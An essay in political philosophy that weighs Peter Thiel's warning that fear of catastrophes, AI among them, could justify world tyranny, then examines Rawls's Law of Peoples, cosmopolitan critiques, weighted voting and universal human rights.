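The investor Peter Thiel fears that the argument from common dangers could persuade people to accept a tyranny. He set out this view in four lectures on the Antichrist, the final tyrant whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. He gave them in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and again in Rome on 16–18 March 2026, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. Fortune (2026) reports that Thiel imagines the Antichrist as a protector rather than a mad scientist, someone who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk.

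Thiel had already discussed the idea in a 2024 conversation for the Hoover Institution, drawing on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In Solovyov's *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), a brilliant philanthropist writes a bestseller, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. Europeans make him their president and then their emperor, and he soon rules the whole world. After ending war and hunger, he calls the Christian churches to a council and offers each what it has always wanted, such as a restored papacy for the Catholics. Most accept. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the story ends when an Orthodox elder asks him what he believes about Christ, and the emperor cannot answer.

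Solovyov's emperor wins power largely because people admire him, which is not very convincing. According to WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, Thiel thinks the older stories don't explain what would bring the Antichrist to power, and that the explanation is fear of other catastrophes. People terrified of nuclear power, fossil fuels or AI will welcome anyone who promises to protect them. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes his prediction that the Antichrist will take power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop".

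In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in the Christian magazine First Things in 2025, Thiel and Sam Wolfe trace the idea that common dangers call for a single authority through several works of fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien invasion, and the frightened Americans and Soviets set up a world government. In the Japanese series *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses scientific knowledge. Thiel and Wolfe also cite a 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None?*, which presented world control of atomic energy as a choice between life and death. They restate that choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say that a Christian should answer "Neither" and hope for new technologies and miracles.

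Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July 2026. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. They think he believed he was living in the end times. They compare Solovyov's emperor, who boasts of bringing peace where Christ brought the sword, to the theologian Hans Küng and his plan for a global ethic.

### Which danger people neglect

Thiel's argument can be made without the Bible. He claims that people who worry about nuclear war, pandemics or AI think too little about the risk of a permanent world tyranny, and that their remedies increase that risk. The argument has some merit. Frightened people accept powers that they would normally refuse, and rulers may keep those powers or misuse them. In 1793, when France was at war and facing revolts at home, its parliament created a Committee of Public Safety, which soon governed by terror. The Nazis used a fire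 in the German parliament in 1933 to justify suspending civil liberties, which they never restored.

Suppose that over the next century separate states would have a 10% chance of a global catastrophe and a 1% chance of falling under a lasting world tyranny, while a world state would have a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of tyranny. Someone who looks only at catastrophes will think the world state is five times safer. But if both outcomes are equally bad, separate states are slightly safer, since their risks add up to 11% and those of the world state to 12%. The example supports Thiel's demand that people count both dangers, but it doesn't favour his conclusion, because the numbers are invented and a small change in any of them could reverse the result.

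In the lectures, Thiel called Bostrom, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. This is unfair to Bostrom, who counted both dangers and wrote that better policing and global governance would make it safe to continue developing science and technology.

The claim that governments neglect the danger of a world state is also doubtful. Kant warned in 1795 of a soulless despotism, and no major government wants to give up its sovereignty now. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks. But the US government opposes robust regulation of AI, and in September 2025 it told the UN that it rejected centralised control and global governance of it.

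Thiel could reply that a world state may grow gradually, without anyone choosing it. Reason reports that he sees parts of an "Antichrist-like system" in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which make it hard for people to move their money out of a government's reach. This is a serious point, because people can lose much of their ability to escape even while every state remains formally independent. But it applies mainly to the United States, which taxes its citizens wherever they live and can cut foreign banks off from the dollar. Thiel himself calls America the centre of both a possible world state and the resistance to one.

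According to the Catholic Herald (2026), he also reasons that new technology keeps several powers in existence by renewing the structures that support them, so people who stop inventing out of fear will end up under a single power. New inventions can upset an empire, but they can also help create one. For four years after 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some people urged it to use this advantage to impose a world government. Bostrom's wearable cameras would also be very useful to a world tyrant, and they depend on advances in AI. A government that slowed research on surveillance might therefore make world tyranny less likely.

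### Regulation and self-interest

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theory shuts down debate about regulation. If the people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is a good one. The secular version has a similar fault if it treats every international rule as a step towards world government, because most don't lead to one. States agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the treaty restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. It has worked well for nearly four decades without a world police force or parliament.

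Requiring inspectors to monitor every large computer in the world would give them much more power than the ozone treaty gives anyone. Thiel's warning makes more sense as a set of questions about such a proposal: whether the inspectors can use what they learn for other purposes, whether a state can withdraw, and whether the powers expire unless renewed.

Many critics also point out that the theory suits Thiel's business interests. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and he has invested in AI. In Arc Magazine's summary of the lectures, the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Thiel. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, note that he gave the lectures when investors were worried about an AI bubble. Lichtenberg makes the same complaint about self-interest but does not think Thiel is insincere.

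An argument isn't wrong just because it serves the interests of the person making it. Tobacco companies, for example, would be right to oppose a badly designed tax. But a person's interests are a reason to check the parts of his argument where bias would do the most damage. For Thiel, that means checking how he divides the danger between regulators and the companies they regulate. A company can also help create a tyranny by selling it the tools, so a warning about world tyranny that covered regulators but not surveillance companies would be incomplete. *Reason* notes that the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could serve the Antichrist.

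The biblical evidence is thin as well. Thiel often quotes "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, as the Antichrist's slogan. The verse says sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying these words, and it does not mention an Antichrist. It could just as easily be a warning to those who think a new technology is nothing to worry about.

### Empires as restrainers

The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver gives a religious reply. Thiel often refers to the *katechon*, a New Testament figure who restrains the "lawless one" before the end of the world. Christians first identified this restrainer with the Roman Empire. Schmitt hoped that a few large empires would restrain a universal order in the same way. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) sees the United States, China and Russia moving towards a world of such empires, and thinks Christians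 should not support it.

Palaver argues that a restrainer contains violence in two senses, since it holds violence back but also has violence within it. People who treat it as holy forget the second sense. In March 2024 the World Russian People's Council, led by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and described Russia as a restrainer protecting the world from globalism. This should trouble anyone who opposes a world state for the sake of particular peoples, because Ukrainians are one of those peoples and the supposed restrainer is trying to conquer them.

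Palaver acknowledges Thiel's frequent warnings that the restrainer can turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still puts too much hope in political power. Palaver wants nations to accept limits on their sovereignty and form a union without a centralised world state. He borrows Pope Francis's image of a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, in which each people keeps its own character. Following the French thinker René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford, he also believes that people who renounce revenge do more than empires to hold off catastrophe.

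This might reduce the hatred that leads to wars, but it would do little about Bostrom's 8,000 people. Someone who already wants to destroy a city will not stop because his neighbours are peaceful. Palaver accepts that societies need forces of order, provided nobody worships them, so he could allow for police. He would still have to say what his union of nations should do if a member refused to police its laboratories.

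### Babel and the right of peoples to exist

Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. In paragraphs 7 to 10 he rejects the uniformity of Babel. In Genesis, the people of Babel all speak one language and try to build a tower to heaven, until God gives them different languages and scatters them. In paragraph 64 Leo affirms that peoples have a right to exist. Yet in the fifth chapter he calls for multilateral institutions, through which many states act together.

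According to Lichtenberg, recent reports suggest that Thiel sees Pope Leo's openness to AI regulation as unwitting help for the Antichrist. Leo's encyclical shows that people can want international institutions without wanting a uniform world. He can consistently ask states to cooperate against common dangers while holding that no state may abolish another people.

But a right of peoples to exist also covers peoples without a state, such as the Kurds. The governments that represent them at the United Nations have sometimes tried to suppress their language. A world authority could enforce their right against those governments, but multilateral institutions can do so only if the member states agree. This need for agreement also limits how well multilateral institutions can protect people against common dangers, because a great power can refuse to join a treaty on AI or nuclear weapons, and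 the other states may have no safe way to make it comply.

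## Persons or peoples as the parties to a global order

A treaty binds many people who never agreed to it, because governments sign on their behalf. Anyone who wants a fair global order therefore has to decide whose agreement would make it fair. John Rawls thought the parties to that agreement should be peoples, while critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that they should be persons.

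In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls looked for fair rules by imagining a meeting, the "original position", in which representatives choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides any fact that would let them favour the people they speak for. A representative who doesn't know whether her client is rich or poor has to choose rules she could defend to either. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) extends this method to the whole world.

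### Two meetings

Rawls sets the first meeting within a single liberal society. Each citizen has a representative who does not know the citizen's wealth, talents or religion. Together, the representatives settle the society's basic rights and institutions. Rawls treats the society as closed, so people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death.

At the second meeting, each representative speaks for a whole liberal people. She doesn't know how large or strong it is, or what natural resources it has. She does know that it wants to keep its independence, territory and free institutions, to look after its citizens, and to have the respect of other peoples. Rawls thinks the representatives would agree on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law:

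1. Peoples respect one another's freedom and independence.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and nobody can bind them to an agreement they have not joined.
4. They stay out of one another's affairs.
5. They may defend themselves, but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They accept limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

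The representatives debate how to interpret these principles, but Rawls does not have them choose from a list of rival theories, as the parties at the first meeting do. He thinks they would reject utilitarianism anyway, because no people would accept as a basic principle that another people's gains could outweigh its own losses.

Rawls writes of peoples rather than states because states have traditionally claimed the right to go to war for their own interests and to treat their subjects as they like. His principles deny peoples both powers. He lists only a few urgent human rights, such as freedom from slavery, and a government that gravely violates them may face sanctions or even invasion.

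The representatives would not set up a world state. Rawls follows Kant in expecting one to be either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. They would set up bodies to regulate trade and lend money, and a "Confederation of Peoples" resembling an ideal United Nations. Rawls also allows liberal peoples to merge, as Belgium and the Netherlands might, if the voters of each agree. In principle, all the world's liberal peoples could vote to become one in the same way. His objection to a world state therefore depends on Kant's prediction of how it would turn out, not on any right that founding it would violate.

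### Kazanistan

Rawls repeats the second meeting for peoples that are "decent" but not liberal. A decent people does not attack others. Its law protects basic human rights and serves a common good that includes everyone's important interests, and its officials sincerely believe that it does. It consults its members before making decisions. Rawls argues that such peoples would accept the same eight principles.

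Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices. People of other religions can worship without fear, take part in the country's cultural life and rise to high command in the army. Kazanistan's theologians understand jihad as a spiritual struggle, and its rulers do not seek an empire. Everyone belongs to a group, and each group is represented by a body that must include some of the group's members. The rulers must consult these bodies and give reasons for their decisions. A group that finds the reasons inadequate can protest again, and Rawls imagines that such protests have already won important reforms for women.

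A Christian lawyer in Kazanistan who wanted to be a senior judge could go to church and could object to her exclusion through the body that represents Christians. The government would have to give her group a serious answer, but it could still refuse to appoint her.

Rawls accepts that Kazanistan is not fully just, but he thinks liberal peoples must tolerate it. For him, this means recognising it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples as well as leaving it alone. He thinks liberal governments should not use sanctions, or even subsidies, to make it more liberal.

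Rawls does not claim that any country like Kazanistan exists. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, suggests that the constitutions of Jordan, Malaysia and Singapore, among others, come close. Rawls also says that people may need full democratic rights to be safe from human rights abuses. If they do, no country could be like Kazanistan for long. He still calls something like Kazanistan the best we can realistically hope for. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, rejects this as too pessimistic.

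### A single meeting of all persons

In 1979 Charles Beitz proposed a single original position for everyone in the world, and Thomas Pogge later developed the idea. Each representative speaks for one person, who might belong to any people and so could be a Christian lawyer in Kazanistan. If one in ten Kazanistanis is not a Muslim, the rule reserving high office for Muslims excludes all of them, and a representative of persons has good reason to reject it. Kazanistan's delegate to a meeting of peoples has no such reason, because the rule does not threaten the country's independence.

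Rawls grants that a meeting of all persons, reasoning by his familiar method, would choose equal basic rights and liberties for everybody. Beitz thought it would also choose a global version of the difference principle, Rawls's rule that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, calls Rawls's move from persons to peoples an "anti-individualist shift".

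Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, argues that this move does not fit the rest of Rawls's theory. The representatives at the first meeting want just institutions for the sake of the persons they represent. If they knew that a delegate would later speak for their society abroad, they would ask her to look after those persons' other interests too, including how well off they will be. In *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge makes the same complaint in terms of normative individualism, which he says Rawls relies on within a society but drops between societies, where only the interests of peoples count.

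One of Pogge's proposals shows how much could depend on the delegates' instructions. He suggested a global tax on pollution and on extracting oil and other resources, to raise up to 1% of world output for the poor. In 1994 this would have been about $270 billion a year, and a $2 charge on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of it. Pogge argued that delegates would want the tax if they cared even slightly about their people's standard of living, because no delegate knows whether her people is rich or poor, and extra money does more good in a poor country. He was replying to a 1993 lecture in which, as he read it, peoples cared only about having just institutions. In the 1999 book they also care about their citizens' well-being, which makes his argument stronger.

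A meeting of peoples might therefore reject Rawls's principles too. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, also thinks that representatives of peoples would choose quite different principles once they considered the institutions that shape the whole world. Rawls's critics could be right about distribution, then, without having shown that the parties should be persons. An oil tax might pay for schools in Kazanistan, but it would not allow the lawyer to become a judge.

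It is also unclear which groups would get a delegate. Pogge asks whether the Kurds, the Sami and the Maori would, and whether a person can belong to more than one people. Rawls starts with peoples whose members already want to live under one government and hopes the principles will extend to harder cases. If the Kurds are a harder case, the Turkish, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian delegates could end up speaking for them.

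### Rawls's replies

Rawls holds that a people can be treated as an equal even if it doesn't treat its own members as equals, just as a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms although only the first is a hierarchy. The analogy answers the charge of inconsistency, but a Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave her church and keep all her rights as a citizen, whereas someone who objects to her society's hierarchy would have to leave her country. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, likewise argues that a nonliberal society differs in important ways from a nonliberal view within a liberal society.

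Rawls requires decent peoples to let dissatisfied members emigrate and to help them do it, but he doesn't require any particular country to admit them. He compares the right to emigrate with the right to marry, which also depends on finding someone willing. The comparison offers little reassurance, because failing to find a husband doesn't subject a woman to one, while a woman whom no country will admit still has to live under Kazanistan's laws.

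Rawls also thinks that a meeting of all persons begs the question, because treating everyone as a free and equal citizen from the start guarantees the conclusion that only liberal societies are acceptable. Pogge answers by comparing the world to a country. A liberal country can include both Catholics and atheists, but it cannot be organised both as a liberal state and on the model of the Catholic Church. Similarly, the world can include both religious and liberal states, but it can have only one set of global institutions. Pogge thinks liberals should want those institutions to treat persons as equals, and he sees no reason for them to give this up for people who make no similar concession.

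*Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* defends Rawls by arguing that decent peoples are owed a justification they can accept. The principle is attractive, but it is hard to see why Kazanistan's rulers would deserve such a justification and the lawyer would not. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies to the charge that Rawls permits oppression by distinguishing a state that uses its power to limit differences from one that uses it to oppress. Kazanistan may well be a state of the first kind, but a person kept out of a job can have a fair complaint without being oppressed.

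Rawls's most persuasive reply is that liberal contempt would cause bitterness, and that a decent people is more likely to reform if others respect it. The lawyer might agree, since foreign pressure on behalf of Christians could make her neighbours suspicious of her. But respect will not always work better than pressure. Sanctions probably helped to end apartheid in South Africa, though its government fell far short of Rawls's standard of decency.

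Tan points out that a cosmopolitan can judge Kazanistan unjust without wanting to invade it. Rawls would not object to that, since he writes that liberal peoples have a right to go on criticizing decent ones. The remaining dispute is whether liberal peoples may also put pressure on Kazanistan or deny it equal standing.

To explain why he opposes a permanent global tax, Rawls imagines two countries that start equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and he thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second. Pogge replies that the people left poorer may not have made the choice. Some were not yet born, and in a decent hierarchical society others may have had no part in the decision. But the two philosophers could differ little in practice. Rawls wants rich peoples to help poor ones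 until they can maintain just or decent institutions, and he says that a global tax that stopped at a similar point might differ from his proposal mainly in how it was administered.

### Where the dispute rests on individualism

Suppose two societies are both fully just, but the poorest people in one are poorer than the poorest in the other. A transfer between them could help the poorest people of all and leave both societies just. Rawls, who gives this example, says his theory neither favours nor opposes the transfer. A cosmopolitan favours it because it would help the worst-off person.

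If only individuals matter in themselves, Rawls's indifference to the transfer needs a further defence. Nagel's view that only people under the same sovereign owe each other equality could provide one. So someone can agree with Rawls about the transfer without giving any weight to peoples as such. A normative individualist could also agree with him about Kazanistan, if respect helps people like the lawyer more than pressure does.

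She could not accept Rawls's reason in the case of the transfer, that the final concern should be the justice of societies and not the well-being of individuals. Rawls also says in passing that he believes some cultures and ways of life are good in themselves. That is a value collectivist's belief, but he does not build his argument on it.

In *Rawls on International Justice*, Pogge (2001) asks why decent societies should reject normative individualism. Rawls supposes that they might regard a theory based on the equal worth of persons as too Western. But Islam and Christianity both teach that God will judge each person separately, so a religious ruler could well believe that persons are what ultimately matters and still think that only Muslims should serve as judges.

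### How the choice of unit changes a vote

Rawls's meetings are imaginary, but people who design real international bodies face a similar choice when they decide how to divide votes. The table shows three ways to divide them among three peoples.

| Size of people | One person, one vote | One people, one vote | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 90% | 33% | 70% |
| 90 million | 9% | 33% | 22% |
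| 10 million | 1% | 33% | 7% |

The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If each people in the table had one vote, just over half the members of the two smaller peoples, or about 50 million individuals, could outvote the other 950 million. Rawls's equality among peoples does not require equal votes. He expects peoples to accept some inequalities in their common institutions, with larger peoples contributing more and receiving more in return.

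It also matters whether individuals vote for themselves or through a delegate. Suppose that 55% of the largest people want to ban whaling and everyone else opposes a ban. In a worldwide referendum, the ban would lose by 505 million votes to 495 million. If each people instead sends one delegate, with votes in proportion to its population, the largest people's delegate casts 90% of all votes for the ban, and it passes. The votes of the 405 million opponents in the largest people are in effect counted in favour of the ban.

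In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out how much power delegates should have if every person is to have the same influence through them. Your vote changes what your delegate does only if the other voters in your country are evenly split. If all *n* voters choose independently, as though each were tossing a coin, the chance of this is about

√(2/π*n*)

A member's chance of deciding her people's vote is roughly one in 4,000 in a people of 10 million and one in 38,000 in a people of 900 million. The second people is 90 times as large, but the chance is only about nine and a half times smaller. To make up for this, its delegate must be about nine and a half times as likely to decide the global vote. So a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of her people's population.

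A people's voting power can differ from its share of the votes, however. With the square-root weights in the table, the largest people has 70%, so its delegate would win every time under simple majority rule. If decisions needed three-quarters of the weighted votes, she would have to persuade one of the other delegates. She would then decide the outcome in three of the four ways the other two could vote, while each of them would decide it in one of the four ways the remaining two could vote. That is close to what Penrose wanted for the two larger peoples, but more than he wanted for the smallest. The weights alone work better when there are many peoples and none is nearly so dominant.

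Penrose's argument also assumes that voters decide independently, but compatriots follow the same news and the same parties, so their votes often shift together. If a people's support for a proposal were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the chance that one person's vote decides the matter would be 1/*n*, which is 90 times smaller in the largest people than in the smallest. To compensate, the largest people's delegate would need 90 times as much power as the smallest's, exactly in proportion to population. Since real voters are not fully independent, square-root weights probably give small peoples too much power by Penrose's own standard.

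Poland asked the European Union to adopt square-root weights in 2007, but the other members refused. Most decisions of the Union's Council now need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, so the rule counts both peoples and persons. Under this rule, the largest of the three peoples in the table could pass nothing alone, and the other two could pass nothing without it. But no rule of this kind would help the Christian lawyer, because Kazanistan's delegate would still cast her share of the vote.

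### Dividing power above and below the state

Several philosophers have proposed orders in which states are not fully sovereign but no world state replaces them. Pogge's vertical dispersal of sovereignty comes closest to a federation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states would have final authority in some areas and central world bodies in others, and the world bodies could enforce their laws. Pogge thinks this suits the real world better because being a people is a matter of degree. A Kurdish region, for example, could run its own schools without having to become a state.

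Under Pogge's scheme, the lawyer's protection depends on how areas of authority are divided between the central bodies and the states. The central bodies could overrule Kazanistan if religious discrimination came under them, but the lawyer would be no better off than before if the choice of judges belonged to each state. Tännsjö's question about who has the last word would arise again.

Some rules could be enforced without a central authority. Pogge suggests enforcing his resource tax by having other countries put duties on trade with any country that refuses to pay. This might work well for a debt, because the duties can raise the missing money. It would work less well for the lawyer, because duties on Kazanistan's exports would make her poorer along with everyone else there.

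Philip Pettit's "republican law of peoples" leaves most power with states. It aims to prevent domination, which is exposure to another's arbitrary power. States can be dominated too, by other states, corporations, churches or public bodies such as the World Bank. Instead of a world state, Pettit wants international agencies and forums where governments settle disputes by giving reasons that others can share. He also wants weaker states to form blocs against stronger ones.

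Pettit thinks outsiders would be wrong to take over the responsibilities of a state that is effective and represents its people. A minority therefore depends mainly on its own government for protection. Kazanistan might not count as representative, since it bars non-Muslims from its highest offices. In that case other states should help it become representative, but the lawyer would have to wait for this help to work. Governments in a forum can ask Kazanistan's rulers to explain themselves, but the rulers already have to do that at home.

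Cécile Laborde adds that powerful states can dominate weaker ones through the rules of trade and finance, without threatening anybody. A poor country may be free to reject a trade agreement but have no tolerable alternative to signing it. She argues that reformers need to change unfair rules as well as restrain powerful governments. These reforms would protect Kazanistan from richer countries, but they would not protect the lawyer from Kazanistan itself. The lawyer could still use Laborde's argument, because she too has suffered from a rule without anyone threatening her.

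Iris Marion Young proposed a "decentred diverse democratic federalism". Local bodies would do most of the everyday governing, within global systems that regulate peace and security, the environment, trade and finance, investment, communications and transport, human rights, and citizenship and migration. These systems would build on existing international institutions, and their rules would apply to corporations and individuals as well as states.

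Of these proposals, Young's would protect the lawyer most directly. A global body for human rights could hear her complaint against her own government, and one for migration might find her another country if she lost. But the seven matters include much of what a federal government does. If the body for peace and security could command troops and no state could refuse it, Young's federalism would meet Wendt's definition of a world state. Without that power, its human rights judges would depend on governments to carry out their rulings, as judges on the European Court of Human Rights do.

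Kazanistan's rulers would be more likely to obey if they saw the rights as their own rather than as the creed of richer countries. The judges would therefore need a list of rights that the rulers could accept, and the lawyer would want to know whether that list would include her own.

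## The search for values that all peoples share

The Christian lawyer in Rawls's Kazanistan wants a list of rights that includes her own, and her rulers want a list they can accept without giving in to richer countries. If all peoples share some values, a list based on them could satisfy both. The best-known attempt to write such values down is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948.

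### Writing a declaration for everyone

A UN commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt began drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947. Lawyers had already tried to write a list of rights for the whole world. A committee "representing principal cultures of the world" wrote the American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945), which put freedom of religion first. During the UN drafting, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers in many countries for their views. Jacques Havet, who ran the survey, wrote in UNESCO's magazine that people everywhere were looking for a common denominator, and that the answers reflected nearly all national groups and ideologies. This overstated their range, since most of the answers came from Europe and North America.

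The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits was sceptical. In the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), he asked how a declaration of rights could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. Western powers had justified conquest by claiming that other peoples were backward, and he feared that a list of rights written by those powers would serve the same purpose. He wanted the declaration to include a right to live by one's own traditions.

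The French philosopher Jacques Maritain was more hopeful. The philosopher V. Bradley Lewis quotes his answer when someone asked how people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They could agree, Maritain said, "provided no one asks us why". He was speaking of the thinkers UNESCO had consulted. Pallares Yabur writes in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (2018) that Maritain had only a marginal role in drafting the Declaration itself.

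The drafters took much the same approach, though. When Brazil proposed saying that God had created human beings in his image, the Chinese delegate, Peng-chun Chang, objected that his country had other traditions. He also persuaded the others to drop a phrase saying that nature had given people reason and conscience, so Article 1 says that people have both but not where they come from.

On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, partly because they thought the text gave too little weight to the state. South Africa also abstained. It was introducing apartheid, which conflicted with the Declaration's commitment to equal rights for all races. Saudi Arabia abstained as well, objecting to the articles on marriage and on the freedom to change one's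 religion.

The vote for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. The UN had 58 members, only four of them in Africa, because European states still ruled most of that continent. Governments cast the votes, so the United States voted on behalf of everyone in the country, including Native peoples such as the Makah. The Declaration was also easy to support because it was not legally binding. But even governments that abstained or voted for it insincerely chose not to vote against it, apparently because they did not want to be seen opposing every right on the list.

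### What relativism can support

Herskovits argued that people develop their personalities through a culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for their cultures. He also argued that science has found no way to rank cultures, so we should respect the differences between them. Finally, he held that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a list based on one culture's morality does not apply to mankind as a whole.

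The last step is a form of moral relativism, the view that values hold only within a culture. Relativism cannot give everyone a duty to be tolerant, because tolerance is itself a value, though many people find relativism attractive because it seems to require tolerance. A people whose culture admires conquest would have no duty to leave its neighbours alone. A relativist from a tolerant culture can consistently be tolerant, and can even resist the conquerors, but she cannot consistently say they are violating a duty they share with her.

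The philosopher David Wong, who defends a version of relativism, fills this gap by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we can justify the interference to them. But if that principle binds everybody, at least one value is not relative, and if it binds only those who accept it, the conquerors can ignore it. The theologian Hans Münk, in *Das Projekt Weltethos in der Diskussion*, similarly argues that cultural differences are safe only if people recognise some common rules, because a pluralist order could not otherwise protect itself from those who want to abolish it.

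The second step of Herskovits's argument has a similar weakness. If nobody can rank cultures, nobody can show that their own is superior. That is a good reply to an empire that claims to be civilising others, but not to one that just wants their land.

Herskovits also wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". By that standard, a man enslaved in Virginia in 1850 was as free as he could be, unless his own view of freedom counted as part of Virginian culture. Herskovits cited the fact that slave-owners had helped to write the American Declaration of Independence to show how narrow declarations of rights can be, but that fact is at least as good a reason to extend the rights to everyone.

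He did allow for resistance to bad governments, suggesting that when a political system denies people a say or attacks weaker peoples, one can appeal to the deeper values of its culture. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, suspected that this was a loophole for condemning Nazi Germany. In a reply reprinted in the American Anthropological Association's *10 AAA Statement on Human Rights and Steward's Response* (1947), Steward argued that anthropologists must either tolerate everything or fight intolerance and conquest wherever they find them. An appeal to deeper values also works only if the culture has values that oppose what its government is doing.

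Herskovits's warning about empires was still sound. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands voted for the Declaration while ruling millions of people who had not chosen them. But Article 2 gives the same rights to people in territories that do not govern themselves, so colonised people could use the text against the governments that voted for it.

The American Anthropological Association changed its position in 1999, when its members voted for a declaration that takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline. The Association now holds that anthropologists have a responsibility to object when any society denies its own members, or others, the chance to realise their "capacity for culture". This position keeps Herskovits's idea that people develop through culture but uses it to protect them from their own societies as well as from foreign ones.

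The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* goes further and calls rights inherent in human existence. It also traces their universality partly to their "contingency and contextual relativity", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Perhaps it means that everyone has the same rights but societies can protect them in different ways.

### Who speaks for a culture

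Asian governments made a similar case in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993. They accepted that human rights are universal but said that these rights must be considered in light of national and regional differences and of historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also opposed making aid conditional on human rights and called for respect for sovereignty and non-interference.

Some of this was reasonable, since recently colonised countries had reason to distrust moral instruction from Europe. But the declaration was also convenient for the governments that adopted it. China had sent troops against protesters in Beijing four years earlier, and Burma's generals had ignored the result of an election they lost in 1990. Neither government had consulted its people about whether obedience was part of their culture. More than a hundred Asian non-governmental organisations, which also met in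 Bangkok that spring, welcomed cultural pluralism but rejected cultural practices that violate universal human rights, including women's rights.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that Asian traditions contain their own support for tolerance and freedom. In a lecture published by the Carnegie Council (2001), Walzer finds Sen's case convincing and makes a similar one from within Judaism. These arguments show that a tradition contains rival views, not that Asian or Jewish traditions are mainly liberal. A government that cites its culture is therefore usually choosing one of those views.

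### A minimum inside many moralities

In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) offers an alternative to relativism that begins with the Bible. He distinguishes two ways of believing in universal values. One is "covering-law" universalism, the view that one account of the good life or the just society is correct for everybody. People who think they have found it tend to regard others as backward, and some try to enforce it abroad. The British poet Rudyard Kipling, for example, wrote of the English bringing law and roads to less fortunate peoples.

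Walzer calls the other kind "reiterative" universalism. In the book of Amos, God asks the Israelites whether he did not also bring the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. Walzer takes this to mean that each people has its own liberation, which need not lead to the same laws as Israel's. On this view, oppression is wrong everywhere, but peoples who escape it may live in very different ways.

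He compares this to a hundred architects, from different times and places, who each design a home. None is trying to design the one perfect home that would make the others unnecessary. The homes will all share some features because people have to live in them, and critics can use those features to judge them. Moralities similarly overlap in condemning murder, betrayal and oppression, though they differ much more about what is good.

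In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer describes the values that all peoples share as a moral minimum. He recalls watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, although he knew little about Czech politics. They wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests, and people anywhere could support those demands. But when the marchers came to design a health service, they would argue about justice in terms drawn from their own history, and outsiders would have less to contribute.

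Walzer therefore holds that people learn a full morality first, and notice what it shares with other moralities when a crisis brings them together. Peoples do not build their moralities on the shared minimum, and he thinks no one can express that minimum in neutral words. He writes that a universal state might have to use Esperanto and follow an "Esperanto-like code", in which no existing culture would recognise itself.

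This is part of Walzer's case against a world government, but it applies mainly to a world state that tries to make its peoples alike. He accepts that even a multinational empire is compatible with reiteration if it lets each nation live in its own way, and a world federation could do the same.

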